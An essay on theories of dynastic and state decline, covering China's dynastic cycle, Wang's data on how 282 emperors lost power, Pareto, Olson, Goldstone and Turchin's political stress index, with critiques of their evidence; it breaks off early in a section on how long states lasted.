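Chinese historians described a familiar sequence of events between one transfer of the mandate and the next. The war that brings a new dynasty to power kills or scatters many people, so land is plentiful. The new government surveys the land, settles farmers on it and taxes them lightly. As the population grows, the plots get smaller, and families borrow after one bad harvest and sell their land after another.

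Much of a dynasty's later trouble starts when small farmers sell their land. *A Model of Demographic Cycles in a Traditional Society*, by the historian Nefedov, presents a mathematical model of ancient China built around these sales. Its variables include the area under crops, grain reserves, land sales, the growth of large estates, and the movement of peasants into tenancy or craft work. Powerful landowners were good at avoiding taxes, so each sale to one of them left the remaining small farmers with a larger share of the taxes.

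Emperors paid officials little and tolerated the extra charges that officials collected for themselves, which increased what people had to pay. The economist Yinan Li, in *A Theory of Dynastic Cycles*, argues that this problem gets worse with time in any dictatorship. A dictator has to delegate power, and his death interrupts control over his officials. Later rulers are weaker, so officials add more surcharges and citizens pay more in total. In Li's model, death and delegation together make the end of every dictatorship inevitable, even if no ruler is especially wicked.

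Emperors who had grown up inside the palace relied on eunuchs or on their mothers' and wives' relatives, who fought the regular officials for influence. While they fought, local governments let dikes and granaries decay. A drought that an earlier administration could have managed became a famine, and hungry farmers joined rebel bands.

The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) followed this sequence closely. Its founder, Zhu Yuanzhang, was the orphaned son of poor peasants, and his government drew up detailed registers of households and fields. Over the next two centuries many landowners dropped off the registers. A chief minister, Zhang Juzheng, ordered a new survey around 1580, but the emperor disgraced him after his death. In the 1620s the eunuch Wei Zhongxian had leading officials of a rival faction tortured to death. The court kept adding land surtaxes to pay for its war with the Manchus. Drought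 struck the northwest. In 1644 the rebel Li Zicheng, who is said to have lost his job when the government closed post stations to save money, captured Beijing, and the Chongzhen emperor hanged himself. A Ming general then joined forces with the Manchus, who drove Li out and kept the city.

It's hard to say whether Chongzhen was a bad emperor. He got rid of Wei Zhongxian soon after taking the throne, and he worked hard. He inherited an empty treasury and faced unusually cold, dry weather. But he executed his best commander in the northeast and constantly replaced his chief ministers. He reportedly complained that his ministers, not he, were the sort who lose a state. By the standard of the mandate, he was a bad emperor because the Ming fell.

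### Histories written for later rulers

A new dynasty might rule better than the last by learning from its mistakes, and Chinese governments deliberately tried to do this. From the Tang (618–907) onwards, the state officially compiled histories of earlier dynasties. The most famous book meant to instruct rulers is the *Zizhi Tongjian*, or *Comprehensive Mirror in Aid of Governance*, which the Song official Sima Guang completed in 1084. Its 294 volumes, about three million words in all, cover events year by year from 403 BCE to 959 CE. The political scientist Yuhua Wang writes in *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?* that the emperor wanted his successors to learn from earlier rulers and avoid their errors. Mao Zedong said he had read the *Zizhi Tongjian* seventeen times.

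Rulers learned from past failures, but often only from the most recent one. The Qin gave no territories to members of the royal family and collapsed within fifteen years of unifying China. The Han therefore made the emperor's relatives kings, and in 154 BCE seven of those kings rebelled. The Wei, who replaced the Han in 220 CE, kept their princes weak, so nobody in the family could stop a clan of generals from taking the throne. That clan founded the Jin and gave armies to its own princes, who fought a civil war from 291 to 306. Because regional commanders had torn the Tang apart, the Song put civilians in charge of the army. They had little trouble from their generals after that, but lost the north to invaders in 1127 and the rest of the country in 1279.

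The histories are also poor evidence about who ruled well. The ruling dynasty sponsored the history of the one it had replaced, and it wanted the old rulers to seem to deserve their fall. Historians therefore tended to portray each dynasty's founder as virtuous and its last emperor as depraved. Han writers even reported that the first emperor of Qin was illegitimate. Because historians already knew who had fallen when they judged the rulers, a scholar who takes these portraits at face value will find that bad rulers nearly always fell.

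### Usher's farmers, bandits and rulers

In *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (1989), the economist Dan Usher showed that a dynastic cycle, which he defined as a periodic alternation between despotism and anarchy, can occur without anyone's morals changing. The society he described has farmers who grow food, bandits who steal it, and rulers who tax the farmers and hunt the bandits, both for their own benefit.

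Starting from a time of order, the model works as follows:

1. The number of farmers grows, but the amount of land doesn't, so each farmer produces less.
2. Farmers become poorer, and the surplus available to each member of the ruling class shrinks as well.
3. If poverty stops population growth early enough, society settles into a permanent despotism, which is Usher's "stationary state".
4. If population growth continues until ruling no longer pays, the rulers turn to banditry themselves and order collapses.
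5. Fighting reduces the population, the survivors have more land each, and a ruling class becomes affordable again.

An invented example, much simpler than Usher's model, shows how the third and fourth steps work against each other. Suppose each farmer's output in sacks of grain is 20 divided by the square root of the number of farmers in millions. Rulers take 40 percent in tax, and there is one ruler for every ten farmers.

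| Farmers (millions) | Output per farmer | Farmer keeps | Each ruler receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 16.0 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 144 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 |

Suppose also that a ruler could get 8 sacks from plunder, so he gives up ruling once the number of farmers passes 100 million. If farmers stop having larger families when they are down to 1.5 sacks each, the population stops growing at 64 million and the despotism lasts. If they keep having larger families until they are down to 1 sack each, the population grows toward 144 million, and the regime collapses when it passes 100 million. The rulers are equally selfish in both cases, and only the farmers' response to poverty differs.

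In a working paper, Usher (1986) treated the risk of dying in combat as a major influence on population growth. This may explain why dynastic founders have such good reputations. They take over a country where war has left fewer people on the same land, so farmers can eat well and pay their taxes even if the new government is no better than the old one.

*Dynastic cycle* (Saeed and Pavlov, 2006) describes Feichtinger and Novak's extension of the model, in which rulers and bandits each plan ahead to get the most from the farmers, which produces a stable, endlessly repeating cycle. Saeed and Pavlov's own simulation replaces the rulers with soldiers and starts in balance with 100 farmers, 10 soldiers and 10 bandits. In each run, they added five people to one group. Adding soldiers temporarily reduced banditry and adding farmers temporarily raised output, but all the runs ended at the same point,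 with more of the population in banditry and soldiering than at the start. The land could not support the extra people, so some farmers turned to theft and the government hired more soldiers to stop them.

China's population did fall sharply in some periods of disorder. Officials registered about 56 million people in 157 CE, under the Han, and about 16 million in 280, after decades of war, though part of the drop was people missing from the tax rolls. The Qing are harder to fit into the model. They governed more than 400 million people by 1850, and the Taiping war of 1850–1864 killed at least 20 million, but the dynasty lasted almost half a century after the war.

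### How 282 emperors left office

Wang compiled data on China's emperors and dynasties from 221 BCE to 1911. He counted 49 dynasties, which lasted 70 years on average. The shortest, the Huan Chu of 403–404, lasted less than a year, and the longest, the Tang, lasted 289 years.

The 70-year average must include many dynasties that ruled different parts of China at the same time, because 49 dynasties of that length add up to about 3,430 years and the period is only 2,131 years long. It therefore doesn't describe the traditional cycle, in which one dynasty follows another. A small kingdom with hostile neighbours faced dangers that the Tang did not. The data on premodern states can help show how the lengths are spread around the average.

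Wang also recorded how each of the 282 emperors left office:

| How the emperor's reign ended | Number | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural death** | **152** | **53.9** |
| **Removal by elites** | **76** | **27.0** |
| Elites murdered him | 34 | 12.1 |
| Elites deposed him | 24 | 8.5 |
| Elites made him abdicate | 17 | 6.0 |
| He killed himself under pressure from elites | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Civil war** | **32** | **11.3** |
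| He lost the throne | 20 | 7.1 |
| He died in the war | 10 | 3.5 |
| He abdicated | 1 | 0.4 |
| He killed himself | 1 | 0.4 |
| **External war** | **7** | **2.5** |
| He killed himself | 4 | 1.4 |
| He abdicated | 3 | 1.1 |
| **Family** | **6** | **2.1** |
| A son murdered him | 5 | 1.8 |
| A concubine murdered him | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Other** | **9** | **3.2** |
| He died from an elixir | 4 | 1.4 |
| He abdicated voluntarily | 4 | 1.4 |
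| He died in an accident | 1 | 0.4 |

Elites caused 58 percent of the 130 exits that were not natural deaths, while only seven emperors lost power through foreign war. Wang found that most dynasties also fell to people who had held positions under them, because such people knew how the government worked and where it kept its weapons, grain and maps. Li Yuan, who founded the Tang, had been a governor under the previous dynasty. When Liu Bang, the founder of the Han, took the Qin capital, an adviser who had been a magistrate's secretary went straight for the palace maps. Most leaders of famous peasant revolts failed.

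This partly depends on who counts as elite. Liu Bang had been a patrol officer in a county town, far from the imperial court. Zhu Yuanzhang, the founder of the Ming, had begged for food as a young man. Wang lists Li Zicheng among the peasant leaders who never took the crown, but Li captured Beijing and declared himself emperor, though he held the city for only about six weeks. The general pattern probably survives these cases. It fits poorly with a theory in which suffering subjects bring down a dynasty by withdrawing their support, since such subjects seldom decided who ruled next.

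The table also cannot show whether the emperors who lost their thrones were the bad ones. Ministers and generals often removed child emperors who had hardly ruled. Mencius would have wanted to know how the people were living, which Wang's figures don't cover.

Wang found that 130 emperors, or 46 percent, named a crown prince, and that these emperors were 64 percent less likely to be deposed than the rest. He explains this with the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that elites start planning for life under the heir and have less to gain from a coup. An heir might also want to take the throne early, but a son can usually wait for his father to die. Wang contrasts the Mongol emperors of China, who often chose successors by seniority within the clan or by election, with the later Ming emperors. Only a third of the Mongol emperors were sons of their predecessors, and they reigned for 10.8 years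 on average, compared with 17.8 years under the Ming.

Naming an heir may not be the whole cause of that 64 percent gap. An emperor who loses his throne after six months has had little time to name anyone, and a child emperor has no son to name. Both would make emperors with crown princes look safer even if naming one had no effect. Wang says that more than half of those who named a prince did so within five years of taking the throne, which means many of those who did so later had already survived the early part of their reign. His short chapter doesn't explain how the analysis dealt with this.

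In a later book, *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), Wang argued that emperors lasted longer as the state grew weaker. Until the late Tang, great families with marriage ties across the country dominated the government. They wanted a strong central state and were united enough to overthrow an emperor. Rebellions in the late ninth century destroyed most of them. The officials who replaced them had mainly local connections, preferred to keep taxes low and protect their own districts, and found it hard to act together against the throne. Emperors became safer while the state collected a smaller share of the country's income. If Wang is right, the long reigns of later emperors are partly a sign that the government had less power to help or harm its subjects.

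### What historians object to

The American historian John K. Fairbank called the dynastic cycle "a major block" to understanding Chinese history. He thought it valid only as a fairly superficial political pattern lying over deeper technological, economic and social change. Between the middle of the Tang and the end of the Song, much of the population moved south to the rice fields of the Yangzi, printing spread and trade grew enormously. The change of dynasty in 960 explains very little of this, and someone who sees the same story in every dynasty will wrongly conclude that China did not change.

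The historian Morris Rossabi objects that the cycle puts too much weight on emperors and their courts. It also makes periods without a strong dynasty, or without one ruling all of China, seem unimportant. Those periods are especially useful for judging the mandate, because several houses claimed it at once and their subjects could sometimes compare them.

Fairbank's objection does not refute the whole theory. The pattern he thought superficial concerns who held the throne and how they lost it, which is essential to understanding how bad rulers are corrected. Usher's model avoids the moral language that historians dislike and explains the repetition by pressure on land. But it works only if the land's productivity stays roughly constant, and China's rose with new crops and better farming. The Qing could feed several times as many people as the Han, so the population at which a regime could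 no longer pay for itself kept changing.

### The Communist Party's answers

In July 1945 Huang Yanpei, an educator and a leader of the China Democratic League, visited the Communists at their base in Yan'an. He told Mao that he had seen many families, groups and governments rise quickly and collapse just as quickly, and asked how the Communists would escape the cycle. Mao said they had found a new path. "It is called democracy," he said, and the government would not slacken as long as the people supervised it.

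Popper would have asked whether the people could dismiss the government as well as supervise it. After 1949 they could do neither very effectively. In the 1957 campaign against critics of the Party, officials labelled Huang's son, the engineer Huang Wanli, a rightist. He had opposed a planned dam at Sanmenxia on the Yellow River, warning about silt. After the dam began operating in 1960, its reservoir rapidly filled with silt, and engineers had to rebuild the dam.

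For decades the Party considered Huang's question settled because it believed that dynastic cycles belonged to feudal societies and couldn't occur under socialism. The collapse of the Soviet Union changed its mind. Wang Junwei, a scholar at the Party's own history institute, has called the Soviet case a "painful lesson" for a ruling Marxist party that stops reforming itself. Jiang Zemin raised the problem of the cycle in 1993, and Hu Jintao did so in 2004.

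Xi Jinping's solution is "self-revolution", by which he means the Party finding and removing its own corruption. In November 2021 the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on its history that presented self-revolution as the "second answer" to the cycle, alongside Mao's. In 2022 Xi told the Party's discipline commission that it should work like an immune system, eliminating viruses and keeping the Party from collapsing when its leaders die. In December 2024 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, was still explaining why self-revolution was necessary and how to carry it out. The discipline commission reported punishing 889,000 people that year.

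Such a campaign can remove many bad officials, but it is much less clear how it would remove a bad leader, since the leader directs it. The successful autocracies that Besley and Kudamatsu studied depended on insiders who could replace the leader and keep their own positions. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit. Wang, writing shortly before the People's Republic reached his 70-year average in 2019, thought that Xi's campaign was antagonising the political elite, the group that had brought down most dynasties. He also noted that nobody knew who would succeed Xi.

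## Modern theories of elite decay

Chinese emperors had more to fear from ministers, generals and other members of the elite than from foreign armies. Modern theorists have mostly traced decay to such people rather than to the ruler's character. The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) thought that a governing class falls when it stops admitting able outsiders. The American economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998) blamed organised interest groups, which multiply during long periods of stability. Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, and Peter Turchin, whose earlier model dealt with asabiyya on an empire's frontiers, trace crises to population growth, falling wages, rivalry within the elite and government debt.

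### Pareto's circulation of elites

Pareto imagined giving everyone a mark from 0 to 10 for success in their own occupation. The best lawyers and the best thieves would both get 10, because the marks measured skill, not virtue. He called the people with the highest marks the elite, and those among them who influenced government the governing elite. A chess champion would belong to the elite but not normally to the governing elite.

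The children of a governing elite inherit its positions but only some of its ability, while able people keep appearing outside it. Suppose a country has 1,000 people in ruling families and 99,000 outside them. One in ten people in the ruling families can govern, compared with one in fifty of everyone else. There are then 100 able people in the ruling families and 1,980 outside them. Rulers who recruit from outside gain talent and deprive their opponents of leaders. If rulers don't recruit able outsiders, these outsiders accumulate until they can take power.

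In *The circulation of elites*, MacIntyre quotes Pareto comparing the movement of people into and out of the governing class to a river. Normally the class changes slowly and continuously. When the flow slows, people who lack the qualities needed to keep power collect at the top, "shrinking from the use of force", while people willing to use it come forward below. Pareto compared the new elite's takeover to a flood, after which the slow change resumes. He also called history a graveyard of aristocracies. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto's Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) lists the ways aristocracies tried to keep power: nepotism, heredity, educational privilege and co-opting their rivals.

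Co-opting rivals may not be enough to keep a ruling class in power. In *The Mind and Society*, Pareto distinguished governments that depend mainly on force from those that depend on cunning, and he called the people who run them lions and foxes, after Machiavelli. Lions are loyal to family, faith and country, and will fight for them. Foxes are good at bargaining, persuading and scheming. Lions usually win power, but foxes do better in peacetime government, and they prefer to buy off opponents rather than fight them. A governing class can therefore recruit talented people for generations and still end up with nobody willing to defend it. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Pareto's Theory on Cycles of Elite Succession*, read Pareto as saying that new rulers learn guile and admit ambitious people from the masses but never keep power permanently.

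In Pareto's theory, an overthrow replaces rulers who can't hold power with people who can. The newcomers may be no better at running a treasury or a famine relief office. The theory also becomes circular, like the Mandate of Heaven, if the only evidence of the newcomers' superiority is that they won. Gordon Welty argues in *Teoría de las Élites de Pareto* that Pareto's class of elites turns out to include the whole population, which leaves Pareto's general theory empty. Welty thinks the theory is meaningful only for economic elites in markets without competition.

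A defender of Pareto could avoid the circularity by counting how many outsiders a governing class admits before it falls. Venice is an awkward case because it began restricting its Great Council to families that already had seats in 1297, yet the republic lasted another 500 years. Napoleon ended it, with little help from the Venetians it had shut out. The council did admit thirty families in 1381, after a war with Genoa, and more than a hundred bought their way in from the 1640s onwards. Pareto could call that circulation, but if so little of it can keep a regime going for centuries, his theory gives little idea of how much a regime needs.

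*Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (2025) simulates a power struggle in which people with power gain more of it easily and members of the elite fight one another. With some settings, long quiet periods end in sudden upheavals, after which another group takes over or disunity persists. Neither mechanism requires the rulers' abilities to decline. According to the paper, there is little detailed quantitative evidence on how political power is distributed in real societies. This makes it hard to tell whether this account or Pareto's is closer to the truth.

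### Olson's distributional coalitions

Olson set out his theory in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He began with the difficulty of getting people to act together. If a tariff raises the price of steel, every steelmaker benefits, including those who paid nothing towards the lobbying. A few large firms can overcome this by making a deal, but the millions of people who buy things made of steel can't. Even small groups need time and luck to organise, and once organised they seldom disband. A country that stays stable for long enough therefore accumulates lobbies, cartels and trade unions. Olson called them distributional coalitions because they mostly try to get a larger share of the country's income and do little to increase it.

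A small coalition has almost no reason to care what it costs everyone else. Suppose its members earn 1 percent of national income, and a new regulation would bring them $10 million but cost the country $500 million. Their share of the cost is $5 million, so they gain $5 million overall. They would gain from any such rule that cost the country less than $1 billion, a hundred times the benefit. A group whose members earned 30 percent of national income would bear $150 million of the same $500 million cost and would oppose the regulation. Olson called such groups "encompassing" and expected them to behave much better.

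Coalitions also slow an economy by defending existing jobs and methods against new ones. In Olson's theory, a dictatorship that crushes independent organisations, or a foreign army that occupies the country, destroys these coalitions, and the economy grows quickly once order returns. This would explain why the losers of the Second World War grew so fast afterwards. In the 1950s income per person grew by around 7 percent a year in West Germany and Japan, and by a little over 2 percent in Britain, which had avoided both invasion and revolution for centuries. Olson also compared American states, counting each one's age from its admission to the union, or from 1865 if it had belonged to the defeated Confederacy. He found that the younger states, which had had less time to accumulate coalitions, grew faster in the 1960s and 1970s.

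Critics offered the simpler explanation that poor countries with educated workers can grow fast by copying richer ones. West Germany and Japan had skilled workforces, ruined factories and American technology to imitate. The same objection applies to the American states, since the South had lost a war but was also the country's poorest region. German and Japanese growth later slowed, as Olson would have predicted if coalitions were building up again, but it would also have slowed if the two countries had caught up.

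Sweden had powerful unions but grew well for decades. Olson argued that this was because nearly all Swedish manual workers belonged to one confederation, so large that its own members would suffer much of any damage it did to the economy. Switzerland was rich despite having been stable for longer than almost any other country, and he thought this was because its constitution made it difficult for lobbies to get new laws passed. Both explanations are plausible, but they make his theory harder to test, because a researcher now has to know what kind of coalitions a country has as well as how long they have had to form. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies in 1997 and found no link between how many groups people joined and how fast their economies grew. Ten years later, Jac Heckelman reviewed a quarter-century of statistical tests and judged them generally supportive of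 Olson. There is reasonable evidence that coalitions slow growth somewhat, but the famous contrast between Britain and Germany is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Olson thought a country could recover without losing a war. A government can repeal laws that protect special interests, enforce competition rules against professions and unions as well as firms, and open its borders to trade. A domestic cartel can't keep prices high if customers can buy from abroad. But the coalitions are already organised and will resist all of this.

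Olson's theory also implies that a change of regime may accomplish nothing if it leaves the old coalitions in place, as when a coup replaces the president but not the landowners, unions and army officers. When defeat does remove them, the country benefits even if the fallen government had been governing as well as the coalitions allowed.

### Population growth, surplus elites and debt

Goldstone developed his theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), and his most detailed case was England before the civil war of the 1640s. England's population grew from under 3 million in 1541 to about 5 million in 1641. With more people looking for work and food, prices rose and wages bought less. Landowners and merchants who profited from cheap labour and expensive grain moved up into the gentry, and more of their sons went to university and wanted posts at court, in the church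 or in the law. The crown's income didn't keep up with prices, so it had less to give them, and it borrowed, sold land and looked for new taxes. By 1640 the king needed money from a Parliament full of people who had reasons to distrust him.

Nefedov, Turchin and others extended this account, which they call structural-demographic theory. Like the Chinese historians' sequence, it includes shrinking plots and an empty treasury, but it puts more weight on competition among elites. Elite overproduction means that more people seek elite positions than there are positions. Some of those who miss out become what Turchin calls counter-elites, people with the education and ambition to lead a revolt. Hong Xiuquan, who started the Taiping rebellion against the Qing, had repeatedly failed the examinations for official posts.

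The theory links poverty to elite overproduction. When wages fall behind economic growth, employers keep more of what workers produce, and more people become rich enough to join the elite. The elite prospers for a while, but then its numbers grow faster than its income, so the average member gets less and members compete harder for public office. They also compete by spending, which raises the income a family needs to keep its position.

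Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but the event that releases it is very hard to predict. Nobody could have forecast that a fruit seller's suicide in Tunisia would set off the Arab Spring.

### Turchin's political stress index

Goldstone proposed a single number to measure this pressure. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, revised the formula. His index, written Ψ, is the product of three parts:

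Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- **Mass mobilisation potential (MMP)** = (1/w) × (share of people living in cities) × (share of people aged 20–29). Here w is the relative wage, which is a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. Low wages give people a grievance, cities make it easier to gather, and young adults are easier to recruit.
- **Elite mobilisation potential (EMP)** = (1/ε) × E/(sN). Here ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, E is the number of people in the elite, N is the population and s is the number of government employees per person. The fraction E/(sN) gives the number of elite members per government job.
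- **State fiscal distress (SFD)** = (government debt divided by GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government).

Turchin had no direct figures for elite incomes, so he assumed that the elite divides the income that workers do not receive. If e is the elite's share of the population and about half of the population works, then ε = (1 − 0.5w)/e. The table applies these formulas to an invented country at two dates.

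| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage (w) | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Share living in cities | 50% | 60% | |
| Share aged 20–29 | 15% | 18% | |
| **Mass mobilisation potential** | **0.075** | **0.135** | **× 1.8** |
| Elite share of population (e) | 1% | 2% | |
| Government employees per person (s) | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| Relative elite income (ε) | 50 | 30 | |
| **Elite mobilisation potential** | **0.010** | **0.033** | **× 3.3** |
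| Debt as a share of GDP | 40% | 60% | |
| Share who distrust the government | 30% | 50% | |
| **State fiscal distress** | **0.12** | **0.30** | **× 2.5** |
| **Stress index (Ψ)** | **0.00009** | **0.00135** | **× 15** |

Only changes in the index are meaningful. It rose fifteenfold, although no input more than doubled, because the formula multiplies the parts together. This method assumes that angry workers are much more dangerous when the elite is divided and the government is short of money. If any one part were close to zero, the index would be too, however bad the others were.

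The elite's numbers matter most because they enter the calculation twice. A larger elite means more candidates for each job and a smaller income for each member, so doubling e quadruples the second part even if wages don't change. If a researcher overestimates the elite's numbers by 20 percent, the index therefore comes out 44 percent too high.

### Where the numbers come from

Turchin calculated e for the American elite from wages rather than from a count of its members. In his model, e rises each year by μ₀(w₀ − w)/w, where w is the relative wage, w₀ is the wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets the speed. For the twentieth-century United States he set w₀ at 1 and μ₀ at 0.1, and scaled e so that it averaged 1 before the Second World War. If the relative wage stayed at 0.8, e would rise by 0.025 a year and double in forty years, as in the table. With μ₀ at 0.05,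 e would grow half as much, and the index in the table would rise about eightfold instead of fifteenfold.

Turchin acknowledged that μ₀ determines the size of the swing, and said that the shape of the curve follows the wage curve for any reasonable values. The timing of the increase is therefore better evidence than its size. Because the curve follows wages, a single wage series drives workers' grievances, the number of elites and elite incomes, so the parts of the index are less independent than they look.

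His model implied that the elite's share of the American population had roughly tripled since 1980, and he checked this against figures on household wealth. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million in constant dollars rose from 2.9 to 6.3 percent, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29 to 1.26 percent. The predicted tripling lies between these two increases. His evidence on competition for office is weaker. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54 percent between 2000 and 2010, but most of that growth came in the 2010 election, and the number fell in 2012.

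Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who also worked with the index, say that some of its components need "modelling, extrapolation or an educated guess", but they still thought it worth refining. Modellers can publish their data and code, as Turchin later did, so that others can see how far the result depends on the guesses, though this doesn't help much with a society that left no wage records.

### Testing the theory on past crises

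For the American Civil War, Turchin modelled four northeastern states from 1790. As farmland filled up, people moved to the cities, and after about 1820 wages fell behind economic growth. In the model, the elite grew from about 1 percent to 2 percent by 1860, mostly after 1840. The political stress index stayed low until 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s, just before the war. He held the government's finances constant because there was no fiscal crisis.

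The rise comes at the right time, but the model does not include slavery, which is what the two sides were fighting about. Turchin concentrated on the North because he thought the main pressures came from there, while the South was on the defensive. Wages in Massachusetts might explain why politics became so bitter, but not why the country split where it did.

In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and Nefedov studied eight cycles in England, France, Rome and Russia, most of them two or three centuries long. In each, growth led to crowding, then to a crisis and a depressed period with fewer people and fewer elites. England after the Black Death suggests that popular poverty is not the main cause of upheaval. The plague of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of the population, and wages rose because workers were scarce. Yet nobles deposed kings and then fought the Wars of the Roses, from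 1455 to 1485. Turchin and Nefedov argue that there were still too many nobles for the reduced income from land, and that the country settled only after war and impoverishment had reduced their number.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, list about twenty crises that researchers have studied using structural-demographic theory, including the English and French revolutions, the fall of the Ming and the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that Goldstone's first test was partly circular because he had built the theory from the same history. But they argue that the later studies brought in new data, and that a theorist can fairly "predict" a past event if he didn't know its details when he made the theory.

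That answers the charge of circularity well, but it doesn't deal with the choice of cases. Nearly every case on the list is a crisis. Britain in the age of the Chartists, the mass movement for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, is one of the few that did not end in revolution or civil war. Such a list can show that elite overproduction often came before crises, but not how often it leads to them. To find out whether pressure produces crises, a researcher would also need many periods in which the index was high and little happened, and periods in which it was low and the regime fell anyway.

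### The forecast of 2010

A forecast avoids these problems because researchers make it before they know which crises will happen. In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. At the time, riots had been declining in the main Western countries for 25 to 40 years. Turchin based the forecast on a model of wages, elite competition and state finances, and published the model's details in 2013.

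Turchin and Korotayev assessed the result in 2020 using a commercial database, the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive. It counts anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, as Ortmans et al. (2017) had expected from calculating the index for that country. Demonstrations and riots also increased in France, Italy and Spain.

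In September 2020 Goldstone and Turchin predicted a turbulent decade for the United States. Four months later a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result of the presidential election. Defenders of their theory can fairly say that the two warned of turmoil when most people saw no reason to worry.

The forecast is still weaker evidence for the index than it seems:

- Turchin and Korotayev tested the database against a separate record of American political violence and found similar trends, but that comparison stopped in 2010. The increase that they count as a success came afterwards.
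- The index did not track unrest within the period for which Turchin calculated it. American riots peaked in the late 1960s, when the index was low. It began rising after 1980, while riots were declining.
- Turchin explains the 1960s by a separate cycle of about 50 years, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Anyone who had simply added 50 to 1970 would also have forecast trouble around 2020.
- Unrest rose at about the same time in several countries, which suggests a shared cause such as the financial crisis of 2008. Turchin and Korotayev accept that modern countries are not truly independent cases, and that the index leaves out influences from abroad.

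They could reply to the second point that pressure takes decades to produce an outbreak, as it did before the Civil War. But unless they specify how long the delay should be, almost any later unrest will confirm the theory. Their measure is also open to question. After 2010, peaceful American demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s. Peaceful marches against the government are one way a democracy corrects itself, so a large increase in them need not mean that a regime is close to falling.

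### What the crisis database adds

Turchin and his colleagues have since built CrisisDB, a database of crises in past societies, partly to answer the complaint about hand-picked examples. Turchin's *End Times* (2023) describes results from about a hundred cases. Three-quarters led to revolution, civil war or both, and in about 60 percent the state ended because it was conquered or broke apart. Many members of the elite lost their positions. If these proportions are right, after most severe crises there was no state left for a better government to take over.

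Daniel Hoyer and colleagues compared 168 crises from many regions and periods in *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (2024) and found no typical crisis. Some brought civil war, epidemics and the death of the ruler, while others brought few of these. In a 2023 study of the Qing, the same team attributed the dynasty's collapse to a fourfold rise in population, a nearly fixed number of official posts and a shortage of money. They argued that natural disasters and foreign attacks could destroy the dynasty only once these pressures were high.

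Hoyer and colleagues' results suggest that structural pressures are a better guide to when a society is vulnerable than to how its troubles will end. The database includes only societies that got into trouble, so researchers can use it to compare mild crises with severe ones but not to estimate how likely a society under pressure is to have a crisis.

### Reforms that came before a fall

Turchin wrote in 2013 that a disaster on the scale of the Civil War was "not foreordained", and his own figures for the United States include a reversal. Between 1930 and 1960 wages grew faster than the economy. The share of workers covered by unions rose from 7 or 8 percent in the early 1930s to more than 25 percent after the war, and the government raised the minimum wage. In his model, the elite shrank slowly as a share of the population until about 1980. The Constitution and the government survived these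 changes. But the Depression and the Second World War also helped, by cutting elite incomes sharply and making workers scarce, so it isn't clear how much reform would have achieved without them.

Britain also avoided a revolution in the 1830s and 1840s. Parliament gave the vote to more of the middle class in 1832 and ended the tariffs on imported grain in 1846, and millions emigrated. Emigration relieves downward pressure on wages, and an empire offers jobs to the younger sons of gentlemen, but few countries have somewhere to send either group.

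Russia's reforms went less smoothly. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, and then reformed the courts, local government and the army. Many landowners lost income, and the universities produced educated young people who could not find the positions they expected, some of whom became revolutionaries. A group of these revolutionaries killed Alexander with a bomb in 1881, but his dynasty ruled for 56 years after the emancipation.

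## How long premodern states and dynasties lasted

The theories of decay described so far all involve damage that builds up over time, as the conquerors' grandchildren grow up soft, small farmers sell their land, or lobbies and would-be officials multiply. If any of these theories is right, the hazard rate, meaning the chance that a surviving regime falls in a given year, should rise with the regime's age. Several researchers have tested this on lists of past states and dynasties and reached conflicting results.

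### Empires that did not seem to age

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) uses the political scientist Rein Taagepera's records of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans fit an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years, which implies that an empire of any age had about a 0.45 percent chance of ending each year.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the last five thousand years and got the same result. The empires lasted 298 years on average, and their median lifespan was 210 years, very close to the 207 expected from a constant hazard with that mean. Their lifespans did not differ significantly from an exponential curve in a standard statistical test, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove they follow one.

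Ciliberti argues that experience never puts an empire safely ahead because its rivals adapt too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. It may explain why old empires were no less likely to fall than young ones, but not why they were no more likely to.

Ciliberti also estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries inside its borders. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half, then stayed at full size until they fell. Those that lasted longer shrank during the last fifth of their existence but were still large at the end. He concluded that rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, were the more likely cause of collapse. But territory is a poor guide to how stable a state is internally. The Ming court, for example, was bankrupt while it still ruled most of China.

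### The evidence that states age

The main evidence on the other side comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). It covers 324 states from MOROS, a list that co-author Luke Kemp compiled, and 291 from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The MOROS states date from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE.

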